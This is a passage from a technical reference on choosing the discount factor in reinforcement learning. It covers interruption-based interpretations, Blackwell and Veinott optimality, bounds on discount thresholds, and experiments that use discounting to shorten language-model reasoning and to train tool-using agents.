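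This condition is easy to break by accident. To save time, engineers often end an episode as soon as the agent has succeeded or can no longer succeed. Episode lengths then differ, and discounting gives earlier successes a higher return. A designer who wants to keep γ below one can run every episode to step H and give the reward only then. This weakens the reward signal. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, discounting shrinks every reward to 0.00004 of its size, unless the designer multiplies it by a constant.

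Discounting is also right if something outside the agent's control stops the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step. The weight γ^T is then the probability of reaching step T, so if an interrupted episode is worth 0, the expected utility is exactly E[γ^T·U]. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets discounting this way for a process that must reach a target before it dies out. The discounted objective is the probability of reaching the target before both extinction and a random deadline independent of the process.

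This interpretation also settles where to put zero. If an interrupted episode has utility u₀ instead of 0, the expected utility is

E[γ^T·U + (1 − γ^T)·u₀] = u₀ + E[γ^T·(U − u₀)].

The right reward is therefore U − u₀, the utility of the outcome minus the utility of an interruption. In the earlier choice between 1 after 100 steps and 0.5 now, taking 0.5 now is correct if an interruption is as bad as an outcome worth 0, because there is a 63 per cent chance of an interruption before step 100. Waiting is correct if an interruption is as good as the outcome worth 1. Postponing a loss can also be sensible, because a harmless interruption may come first.

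Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, treat such a discount factor as part of the environment, not as an artificial one that an engineer adds to make an algorithm work. Their examples of the outside cause are an engine failure and a person shutting down a robot. They warn that a constant γ may misrepresent the risk if the risk depends on what the agent does. A robot that crosses a busy road is more likely to break than one that waits on the pavement, and a constant γ would hide this difference. The designer should then put the risk into the transition probabilities, or let the discount factor depend on the state and action.

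The designer should not count the same risk twice. If the model already gives the robot a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, and the designer adds γ = 0.99 to represent the same risk, the effective discount factor is 0.9801. Success at step 100 then has a weight of 0.13, although the true chance of surviving that long is 0.37.

Realistic risks of interruption often imply a discount factor very close to one. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with one decision per hour and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years contain about 175,000 hours, so γ is 0.7^(1/175,000), or about 0.999998. With one decision per second, 1 − γ would be 3,600 times smaller, because the same risk is spread over more steps.

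The designer may not know the risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about a constant rate of stopping can lead to hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward falls by a smaller proportion with each step of delay. In its derivation, the agent's belief about the rate is a gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown positive number, with parameters α and β and mean α/β. The chance of surviving for t steps is then 1/(1 + t/β)^α. With α = 1 and β = 100, the average rate is 1 per cent per step, and the chance of surviving is 50 per cent for 100 steps and 9 per cent for 1,000 steps. If the rate were known to be 1 per cent, these chances would be about 37 per cent and 0.005 per cent. No single γ gives the right weights, because an episode that has survived for a long time probably has a low rate of stopping. An agent that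 updates its belief as it survives will still keep to its plans.

In the remaining case, the designer dislikes delay itself. If a result loses 1 per cent of its value with each step, its utility is γ^T times its original value, with γ = 0.99, and the agent should maximise the expectation of that utility. *GEM* (2025) gives an example in which some dislike of delay is useful. A small language model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the number was higher or lower. Lower discount factors led to fewer guesses, down to the number needed for binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never takes more than six guesses. In this game, binary search is no less reliable than trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, because both eventually find the number.

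An agent that maximises expected discounted return prefers an uncertain delay to a certain one with the same average. Suppose that success comes either at step 100 for certain, or immediately or at step 200 with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, the certain date has an expected return of 0.37 and the gamble 0.57, because the gain from having the result immediately is larger than the loss from waiting twice as long. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience*, note that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer to gamble on the date of a fixed prize rather than receive it on a certain date with the same average delay. In their experiment, which used real incentives, almost all subjects violated this. So a person who says that each week of delay reduces a project's value by 1 per cent may not want an agent that gambles with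 the deadline. With γ = 0.9999 per step, the gamble's advantage shrinks to 0.00005.

### Success first, brevity second

A designer may want the agent to be as reliable as possible and, among equally reliable policies, to use the fastest. With γ = 1, the agent is indifferent between equally reliable policies, however long they take. With a low γ, it may sacrifice reliability for speed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a factor just below one can make the agent put reliability first and speed second.

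They study language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a step. The model gets 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Longer reasoning takes more time and computation, so a shorter route to the same answer is better.

Let p be the probability that a policy succeeds, L the average length of its successful episodes, and H the maximum length. Ayoub and colleagues count steps from 1, so success at step T has a weight of γ^(T−1). Write ε for 1 − γ. When ε is small, (1 − ε)^n is close to 1 − nε, and averaging over the successful episodes gives

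expected return = p·[1 − ε(L − 1)] + remainder,

where the remainder is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε² in absolute value. As γ approaches one, the return approaches p, and the largest correction is proportional to the length of successful episodes. For example, at γ = 0.9999, 50 extra tokens reduce the return of a policy that succeeds 91 per cent of the time by about 0.0046. The agent would accept them for an improvement in accuracy of half a percentage point but not for a smaller one.

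Their theorem concerns policies that are optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one, known as Blackwell optimal policies. Every such policy has the highest possible p and, among the policies with that p, the lowest L. To see why, compare it with some other policy:

1. If the other policy had a higher p, the difference would stay the same as ε shrinks, while the terms that contain ε would vanish. For γ close enough to one, the other policy would have the higher return, which is a contradiction.
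2. If both had the same p but the other policy had a lower L, the p's would cancel. The next term, which is proportional to ε, would favour the other policy, and it outweighs the remainder once ε is small enough. This is a contradiction too.

One example in the paper has three policies. The hasty one ends at step 2 and succeeds with probability p. The other two always succeed, either at step 3 or by a longer route at step 4, but one takes the longer route more often. Suppose that p is 0.9 and that these two policies take the longer route with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6.

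| Policy | Success | Average length | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasty | 90% | 2 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| Reliable, usually 3 steps | 100% | 3.2 | 0.794 | 0.893 |
| Reliable, often 4 steps | 100% | 3.6 | 0.761 | 0.875 |

The faster of the two reliable policies beats the slower one at every γ between 0 and 1, but it beats the hasty policy only when γ is above 0.915.

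Ayoub and colleagues derive a general bound on how close to one γ must be, but it is far too cautious to use for a language model. For a problem with ten states, probabilities in tenths and a reward of 0 or 1, it requires 1 − γ to be below about 10⁻⁵⁵³. The inequalities behind the γ^H guarantee give a more useful bound. If the most accurate policy succeeds with probability p and every less accurate one with probability at most q, maximising expected discounted return also maximises accuracy whenever γ exceeds (q/p)^(1/H). For success rates of 91 and 90 per cent and a limit of 786 tokens, this threshold is 0.999986. If the less accurate policy saves only 50 tokens, the threshold formula for two plans gives 0.99978.

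These calculations require a gap in accuracy between the most accurate policy and the rest. There may be no such gap during training, because a model's probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Ayoub and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to the model after training, when it always outputs the most probable token. There are only finitely many such policies for answers of limited length, so a threshold below one exists for them.

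### Experiments on language models

Ayoub and colleagues trained four language models on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. They used an algorithm that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An answer's score was

γ^K·(reward for correctness) + (reward for correct formatting),

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They discounted neither the formatting reward nor the tokens of the final answer. When they did discount the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the automatic checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, since a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

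On GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy hardly changed and the responses became 13 to 22 per cent shorter:

| Problems | Model | Accuracy without and with discounting | Average tokens without and with discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% → 91.07% | 218 → 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% → 81.07% | 125 → 109 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% → 64.55% | 491 → 385 |
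| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% → 24.75% | 328 → 258 |

Each figure averages three training runs, with ten evaluations of each. The two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, were trained on one collection of problems and then evaluated on four other tests. Their responses became 14 to 43 per cent shorter. Accuracy rose on three of the tests and fell on the fourth, by 1.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 for Qwen. The largest gains were about 10 points on AMC 2023 and, for Phi-4, 5 points on AIME 2025. These gains are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is more accurate, because both are small competition tests. AIME has 30 problems, so 5 points is fewer than two problems.

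Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor in these results by trial, not from theory. They tried several values, kept those at which training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and from these picked the one with the shortest responses. They therefore required equal accuracy only on the training problems, not on the test problems. The experiments show that one can find by trial a factor that saves tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, but not that a designer could have picked it without looking at accuracy first.

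A further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, shows what happens outside that range. As γ fell, responses on GSM8K kept getting shorter, but accuracy eventually fell too. The theory predicts this, because a low enough γ makes it worthwhile to give up some correct answers for shorter responses.

A small penalty for every token would give the same priorities, and Ayoub and colleagues expect their results to extend to such penalties. But discounting leaves a reward of zero unchanged, so a long wrong answer scores the same as a short one. A penalty per token also applies to wrong answers, and therefore encourages the model to give up early on problems it is unlikely to solve.

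According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, meaning they don't discount, and few researchers have tried lower values to control length.

Experiments with language-model agents suggest that there is good reason to choose the discount factor carefully. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on AppWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent uses several applications to fulfil a request, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. Each step is a whole turn, in which the agent acts and sees the result. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

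With γ = 0.95, the two smaller models took 9 and 20 per cent fewer turns than models trained by a standard method without discounting. The failures were concentrated in medium and hard tasks, where the missing turns were needed. Ma and colleagues call this effect a "length tax". Their training signal also included rewards for partial progress, and discounting affected only the part of the signal that compares individual turns. The agents were therefore not simply maximising E[γ^T·U].

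The threshold formula still shows why a discount factor of 0.95 is so low for tasks like these. At that factor, a plan that takes ten more turns has to be 1.67 times as likely to succeed as the shorter one to be preferred. If the shorter plan works more than 60 per cent of the time, it is preferred even to a longer plan that never fails.

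## Ongoing tasks: how the best policy changes as the discount factor approaches one

When every episode ends by a known step, a designer can calculate a discount factor that is close enough to one. An ongoing task has no last step, so even a tiny advantage per step eventually outweighs any single payment. Suppose an agent chooses once between two plans. The first pays a bonus B immediately and then 1 at every later step. The second pays nothing now and then 1 + ε at every later step. Their returns are

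B + γ/(1 − γ) and (1 + ε)γ/(1 − γ).

The second return is higher when εγ/(1 − γ) exceeds B, which means

γ > B/(B + ε).

With B = 10, the threshold is 0.909 when ε = 1 and 0.999 when ε = 0.01. Without discounting, the second plan catches up after B/ε steps, which is 10 steps in the first case and 1,000 in the second. With discounting, it has the higher return only if the effective horizon exceeds B/ε + 1 steps. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no single γ below one is close enough to one for every problem.

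### Average reward first, then bias

The same trade-off between a one-off gain and a lasting one appears in every ongoing task. Let g be a policy's average reward per step from a given state, and write each reward as g plus a deviation from g. The constant part adds up to g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ), so

expected return = g/(1 − γ) + E[(r₀ − g) + γ(r₁ − g) + γ²(r₂ − g) + …].

If there are finitely many states, the second part approaches a finite number h as γ approaches one. This number is the bias, the total by which the policy's rewards from that state exceed or fall short of its average reward. Therefore

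expected return = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ),

where e(γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches one. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 paper by David Blackwell.

For the two plans with B = 10 and ε = 0.01, e(γ) is exactly zero:

| Plan | Average reward | Bias | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 0.9999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus now | 1 | 9 | 109 | 10,009 |
| More per step | 1.01 | −1.01 | 99.99 | 10,098.99 |

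The first plan's bias is 9 because its first reward is 9 above its average reward and every later reward equals that average. Raising γ multiplies the average rewards by a larger number but does not change the biases. So once γ is close enough to one, the agent maximises average reward first, and maximises bias only among policies with the same average reward.

The expansion also gives a rough rule for choosing γ. If e(γ) is negligible, the policy with the higher average reward wins when

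1/(1 − γ) > (difference in bias)/(difference in average reward).

Here the right-hand side is 10.01/0.01 = 1,001. A designer can therefore get a good idea of the effective horizon the agent needs by estimating how long a better routine takes to make up for the reward lost in starting it.

Deviations from the average reward can continue forever. In the repeated choice between left and right from the start of this reference, always going right earns 0, 2, 0, 2, …. The average reward is 1, and the running total of the deviations alternates between −1 and 0. The return is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 + γ). The second term approaches −½ as γ approaches one, so the bias is −½, halfway between the two running totals.

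Bias depends on the starting state. Suppose a policy has the same average reward g from every state, and we average its discounted values over the states, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Dewanto and Gallagher show that the biases and all later terms then cancel, leaving exactly g/(1 − γ) for every γ. A designer who judged policies by this average would therefore rank them the same way at γ = 0 and at γ = 0.999. But an agent that picks the best action from its current state doesn't maximise this average, because its choices also change which states it visits.

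### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell proved that if there are finitely many states and actions, some policy is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof:

1. For every γ, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. There are only finitely many such policies, so it is enough to compare these.
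2. Under such a policy, the value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With n states, this gives n linear equations for n unknown values. Solving them expresses each value as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
3. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points, so the two values cross finitely often.
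4. With finitely many policies and states, there is a last crossing, at some γ below one. Beyond it the order of the policies never changes, so a policy that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all higher ones.

The theorem can fail if there are infinitely many actions. Suppose an agent can choose any positive whole number c, giving up c units of reward now to receive 1 − 1/c units at every later step. The best c is 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. It keeps growing as γ approaches one, so no single choice is best for all γ close to one.

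*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, with finitely many policies, the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The same policy can be optimal in several separate intervals. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or receive nothing now, 6 at the next step and −8 at the step after that. With discount factor γ, the second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between ¼ and ½. The agent therefore takes the 1 at γ = 0.2, chooses the second option at γ = 0.4, and takes the 1 again at γ = 0.6. Raising the discount factor can thus lower the undiscounted total reward, which here falls from 1 to −2 and then returns to 1.

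Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate in this way any number of times, at any chosen discount factors. Getting the same policy after raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore does not prove that the policy is Blackwell optimal.

Their example has a third option, which pays nothing now, 8/3 at the next step and −16/9 after that. It is worth 1 at γ = ¾ and less at any other γ. Taking the 1 is optimal at every γ from ½ upwards, but the third option ties with it at γ = ¾, so an algorithm might return that option there even though it is worse at every higher γ. The Blackwell threshold, above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, is therefore ¾ rather than ½. Grand-Clément and Petrik say that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlook this distinction.

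### Veinott's criteria

A policy can have the highest possible average reward and still give up a lot of reward at the start. For example, an agent that turns down a bonus of 10 and then earns 1 per step has the same average reward as one that accepts the bonus and then earns 1 per step.

Even if every policy keeps returning to every state, two policies can have the same average reward when only one of them is Blackwell optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher are therefore not quite right to say that average reward is a sufficient criterion in this case because no reward is a one-off. Suppose a worker can do a heavy job, which pays 1 and always requires a step of rest, or a light job, which pays 0.75 and requires a step of rest half the time. Both policies keep returning to both states, and both earn ½ per step on average. But only the heavy job is Blackwell optimal, because it has the higher return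 from the working state at every γ below one. Its bias in that state is also higher, by 1/12.

Arthur Veinott introduced a series of increasingly strict criteria in 1969. They use the full expansion of the return, which is simplest in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ. For small ρ,

γ × (expected return) = g/ρ + h + ρh₁ + ρ²h₂ + …

The factor γ on the left is the same for all policies, so it doesn't affect their order. Each policy has a list of numbers g, h, h₁, h₂ and so on, and Veinott's criteria compare these lists in dictionary order. The criterion at level −1 uses only the average reward g, level 0 also uses the bias h, and level d uses everything up to h_d. Equivalently, a policy is optimal at level d if no other policy has an advantage over it that, when divided by (1 − γ)^d, remains positive in the limit as γ approaches one.

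| First policy | Second policy | Average rewards | Biases | Level that decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 now, then 1 per step | 0 now, then 1.01 per step | 1 and 1.01 | 9 and −1.01 | −1 |
| 10 now, then 1 per step | 0 now, then 1 per step | 1 and 1 | 9 and −1 | 0 |
| 2 now, then nothing | 1 now, 1 next, then nothing | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

In the last row the returns are 2 and 1 + γ, so the first policy is better at every γ below one, even though both policies have the same average reward and the same bias. This often happens in tasks that end. If the agent receives no reward after the end, every policy that is certain to finish has an average reward of zero and a bias equal to its expected total reward. Speed matters only from level 1 onwards, so Blackwell optimality ranks a language model's policies by accuracy first and uses brevity only to break ties.

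A policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is optimal at every level. With n states, being optimal up to level n − 2 is enough, according to *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). If the environment is deterministic and the size of the rewards is fixed, a number of levels proportional to √n is enough.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that γ can be too close to one for a computer, and the higher levels explain why. The two policies in the last row of the table differ in value by only 1 − γ. A computer that stores numbers to about seven digits rounds γ = 0.99999999 to 1, so it treats the two policies as equally good.

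### How high the Blackwell threshold can be

A designer who knew the Blackwell threshold could choose any γ above it and use a standard algorithm. Allamigeon and colleagues give an upper limit on the threshold for problems with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. The limit depends on n, W and M. Some such restriction is necessary because, in problems like the one with ε, an arbitrarily small difference in reward pushes the threshold arbitrarily close to one.

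Under these conditions, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal if

1/(1 − γ) > 1 + 4W·M^(n−1)·C,

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounded down if n + 1 is odd. The proof has three steps. First, the threshold, written as an interest rate ρ, is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, because it is a point where the values of two policies cross. Second, it is enough to compare policies that differ in a single state, which keeps every coefficient at or below H = 2W·M^(n−1)·C in size. Third, the lowest non-zero coefficient is at least 1 in size, and if ρ is below 1/(2H), the terms with higher powers of ρ are too small to cancel it. The polynomial therefore has no root between 0 and 1/(2H).

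For ten states, probabilities in tenths and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, an effective horizon of about 1.8 × 10¹² is enough. The earlier bound from Grand-Clément and Petrik requires about 10⁵⁵³ for the same problem. The new bound is still far too large for a learning agent to use. It doubles when the largest reward doubles, grows 20-fold when an eleventh state is added, and grows a billion-fold when the probabilities have one more decimal place.

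Some problems do require such horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can either wait and earn nothing or repeatedly try to climb a ladder. With ten states and M = 10, each attempt gives a reward of −1, and the agent reaches the top only after nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/10. Any failure sends it back to the bottom. At the top it earns 1 per step forever. The climb takes a billion attempts on average, for a total reward of −1 billion, so it is worthwhile only if the effective horizon is about a billion steps or more. In general, such a ladder requires a horizon of at least (2W − 1)·M^(n−1), which grows exponentially with the number of states n. Waiting has an average reward of 0 and climbing has an average reward of 1, so a designer who cares only about average reward needs the same horizon.

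Without chance, average reward is much easier to maximise. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state ends up in a cycle of at most n steps. Its average reward is a whole number divided by the length of the cycle, so two different averages differ by at least 1/n². The deviations from the average add up to at most 2Wn in either direction, so any two such policies differ by at most 4Wn in the rest of their returns. By the rule for comparing averages and biases, an effective horizon above 4Wn³ is enough. For games in which two opponents take turns, Zwick and Paterson proved a similar bound of 8Wn³ in 1996, and Allamigeon and colleagues' bound is about ⅔Wn³.

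The table shows effective horizons that are enough according to their formulas, with rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

| States | Best average reward, no chance | Blackwell optimality, no chance | Blackwell optimality, probabilities in tenths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 661 | 1,849 | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 5,321 | 1.4 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 667,000 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 8 × 10¹²⁸ |

The third column overstates the horizon that large problems need. Allamigeon and colleagues show that in deterministic problems with rewards of a fixed size, the necessary horizon grows no faster than exp(c√n·log n) for some constant c. They also construct problems where it grows like exp(c(n log n)^⅓), with a different constant, which is still faster than any power of n. Nobody has closed the gap between these bounds.

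In a small task without chance, γ = 0.999 is high enough to get the best average reward with 10 states, and γ = 0.9999 with 20. If the task involves chance, a bound that uses only the number of states, the size of the rewards and the precision of the probabilities can't give a practical γ, because it has to cover the ladder too. A designer also needs to know something about the task itself, such as how long a better routine takes to yield more reward. Many tasks need a much lower γ than the worst case. In a small grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found that a discount factor of about 0.83 was enough for the best average reward.

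### When rewards are rare and far away

Denis studies tasks with only two sources of reward, a small one nearby and a large one far away, such as the earlier choice between staying for ε per step and walking H steps to earn 1 per step. A designer who knows the distance and both rewards can calculate a high enough γ. But Denis proves that knowing any two of these three facts is not enough, because whatever γ the designer picks, some task fits the two known facts and has a threshold above that γ.

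A discount factor only just above the threshold is also unsafe, because an agent usually finds a policy that is close to optimal but not optimal. When ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.9954. At γ = 0.9955, walking has a return of 2.44 and staying has a return of 2.22. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.3 may therefore stay, and earn one hundredth of the possible average reward forever. At γ = 0.999, the returns are 368 and 10, so an error of that size would not change its choice.

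Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that provably finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. In a task with a threshold of about 0.847, Denis set γ above the threshold by less than 10⁻¹⁰ and allowed an error of 0.05. In all five runs, the agent settled on the small reward after about 26 billion steps. With γ = 0.85 and an allowed error of 0.1, it found the large reward in all five runs after about 100 billion steps. In both cases, the allowed error was larger than the difference in value between the two policies, so the algorithm's guarantee did not ensure that the agent would find the large reward.

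### What a high discount factor costs

Computation usually takes longer as γ approaches one. An algorithm that repeatedly re-estimates values can take 44 rounds to reduce its largest error to 1 per cent of the starting error at γ = 0.9, and 4,603 rounds at γ = 0.999. Policy iteration, also known as strategy iteration, uses a known model and alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the known limit on its number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). For some methods that have to learn an unknown game from samples, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Going from γ = 0.99 to γ = 0.999 therefore raises the limit on policy iteration's rounds about tenfold and the number of samples these learning methods need about a thousandfold.

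A very high γ is less of an obstacle if the designer knows all the probabilities and rewards. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that linear programming can then find the optimal policy in time that depends on the number of digits needed to write 1 − γ, not on the effective horizon. With their bound, this number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This helps with planning, but an agent that learns by trial and error still has to experience the distant consequences of its actions.

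According to Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, the worst-case running time of policy iteration grows only polynomially with the size of the problem when the discount factor γ is fixed. If γ can differ between problems, and so be arbitrarily close to one, a common version of the algorithm can need exponentially many rounds, even in deterministic problems. However, they prove that after slight random changes to the rewards, variants of policy iteration solve deterministic games in polynomial time on average. They note that this result can't extend to all problems with chance, because earlier work found some on which policy iteration stays slow even after random changes.

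A higher γ also gives a learning agent noisier data. If one treats discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the task stops after each step, episode length has a standard deviation of √γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999 this is almost 1,000 steps, about as large as the average length, so the agent needs many episodes to estimate a policy's value. In the grid task from Dewanto and Gallagher, discount factors well above 0.83 slowed learning, and lower ones led to worse policies.

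There is also a limit on how much a low γ can cost. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a bound that Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer proved in 2008. If no reward is negative, an agent that uses a factor γ below the appropriate factor γ* loses at most

r_max·[1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest reward. This is the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. With γ* = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an agent that uses γ = 0.9 loses at most 90 out of a possible 100, and one that uses γ = 0.98 loses at most 50. The bound guarantees little unless γ is very close to γ*, and the actual loss doesn't always shrink as γ rises, because of policies that are optimal in several separate intervals.

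### Learning from little data

With little data, a discount factor below the Blackwell threshold can lead to a better policy, even by the designer's own long-run standard. An agent that plans with estimated rewards and probabilities accumulates errors over the whole effective horizon, so a longer horizon makes it more likely to choose a plan that looks good only because of an error. This is a form of overfitting, or fitting the noise in a sample instead of the real pattern.

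The choice between a bonus and a higher reward per step illustrates this. The agent knows that one plan pays 10 now and then 1 per step. The other pays nothing now and then x per step, and the agent must estimate x from data. Its estimate is normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent chooses the second plan if its estimate is above 1 + 10(1 − γ)/γ. The table shows how often it chooses the plan with the lower average reward.

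| γ | Mistakes if x is really 0.95 | Mistakes if x is really 1.2 | Mistakes if both are equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | almost never | almost always | 50% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| 0.999 | 27% | 3% | 15% |

At γ = 0.9, the agent ignores almost any evidence for the second plan. At γ = 0.999, it gives up the bonus even if its estimate is only slightly above 1, which often happens by chance. Overall, γ = 0.99 does best. With 25 times as much data, the standard deviation would be 0.02, and the agent would almost never make a mistake at either 0.99 or 0.999. The best γ therefore depends partly on how much data the agent has.

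*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same U-shaped pattern in experiments with agents that planned using a learned model. Agents did best with an intermediate restriction on the policies that the planner could choose from. The experiments imposed this restriction by lowering γ, by making the agent act at random more often, or by allowing only simpler policies. Random actions and a lower γ had very similar effects, possibly because a long chain of partly random actions makes the distant future harder to predict, so it has less influence on the plan.

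Lowering γ can act as a regulariser, a technique that discourages overfitting. In temporal-difference learning, an agent adjusts its estimate for one state towards the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show that, for several such methods, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping γ unchanged and adding an explicit penalty term to the quantity the algorithm minimises. In their experiments, how well this regularisation worked depended strongly on the amount of data, how the data were distributed, and how quickly the process moved between its states.

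Sparse rewards can be another reason for a lower γ. Dewanto and Gallagher report an argument from Petrik and Scherrer that when most steps have no reward, lowering γ tends to reduce the error in the estimated values by more than it distorts the objective. Lowering γ doesn't help if the only large reward is far away. In the example with ε = 0.01 and a walk of 1,000 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 stays with the small reward even if its estimates are perfect.

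## What is maximised when the discount factor equals one

If every episode ends, a designer can set γ to 1 and maximise the expected total reward. In an ongoing task, the total can be infinite for both good and mediocre policies, or it may never converge. For example, if the rewards alternate between 1 and −1, the running total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

There can be good reasons not to discount. If each step's reward is the welfare of one generation, a factor of 0.99 gives people 100 generations from now about a third of the weight of people alive today. Frank Ramsey, who studied how much a nation should save, called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, in a passage quoted in *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (Nishimura and Stachurski, 2006). Mathematicians have proposed several substitutes for the undiscounted total reward, and these can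 lead to different choices.

### Prompt or delayed

Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, compares the substitutes on a choice between two actions. One gives the prompt stream 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the other gives the delayed stream c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …, which is c followed by the prompt stream. The agent has to decide whether c makes up for the one-step delay.

With discounting, the prompt stream has a return of 2/(1 − γ²) and the delayed one has a return of c + 2γ/(1 − γ²). The difference is

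2(1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) − c = 2/(1 + γ) − c,

which approaches 1 − c as γ approaches one. The agent accepts the delay if c is above 1.053 at γ = 0.9, above 1.005 at γ = 0.99, and above 1 in the limit.

Without discounting, one can compare the running totals. After an odd number of steps the prompt stream leads by 2 − c, and after an even number its lead is −c. Four criteria use this information differently:

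- Average reward divides each total by the number of steps and takes the limit. Both streams average 1, so the agent is indifferent whatever c is.
- Overtaking counts a stream as at least as good as another if its running total eventually stays level or ahead, apart from any shortfall that shrinks to zero. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead keeps changing sides, so neither stream is at least as good as the other.
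- Average overtaking, which Arthur Veinott introduced in 1966, averages the lead over time. The average of 2 − c and −c is 1 − c.
- 1-optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, takes the limit of the discounted difference. This is also 1 − c.

| Criterion | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
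| Overtaking | no comparison | no comparison | no comparison | delayed |
| Average overtaking | prompt | indifferent | delayed | delayed |
| 1-optimality | prompt | indifferent | delayed | delayed |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | prompt | prompt | delayed | delayed |

Average overtaking and 1-optimality compare average reward first and bias second, as in the expansion of the return for γ close to one. The two streams have the same average reward, and their biases are ½ and c − ½, so both criteria rank the streams equally at c = 1. The prompt stream still has the higher return at every γ below one, by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches one. Blackwell optimality is slightly stricter and requires the prompt stream.

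Jonsson calls average reward unselective and overtaking overselective. Economists who study growth often use a weaker form of overtaking, in which a policy is optimal if no other policy overtakes it. Both actions are then optimal for every c between 0 and 2, so this version doesn't help an agent choose between a payment of 0.01 and one of 1.99. If there are finitely many states and actions, the same policies are optimal under average overtaking and 1-optimality. In infinite problems, a policy can be 1-optimal without being optimal under average overtaking.

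### Five axioms for equal treatment of all steps

To examine whether some other selective criterion could do better, Jonsson uses five conditions on how an agent ranks infinite streams of expected rewards. The ranking need not compare every pair of streams.

- Monotonicity: raising the reward at some step, and lowering it at none, makes a stream better.
- Anonymity: swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. This condition expresses γ = 1.
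- Consistency: suppose one replaces all rewards after step n with zeros in two streams. If the same stream is better for every n from some point on, it is at least as good in full.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their order.
- Translation: adding the same stream to two others, step by step, doesn't change their order.

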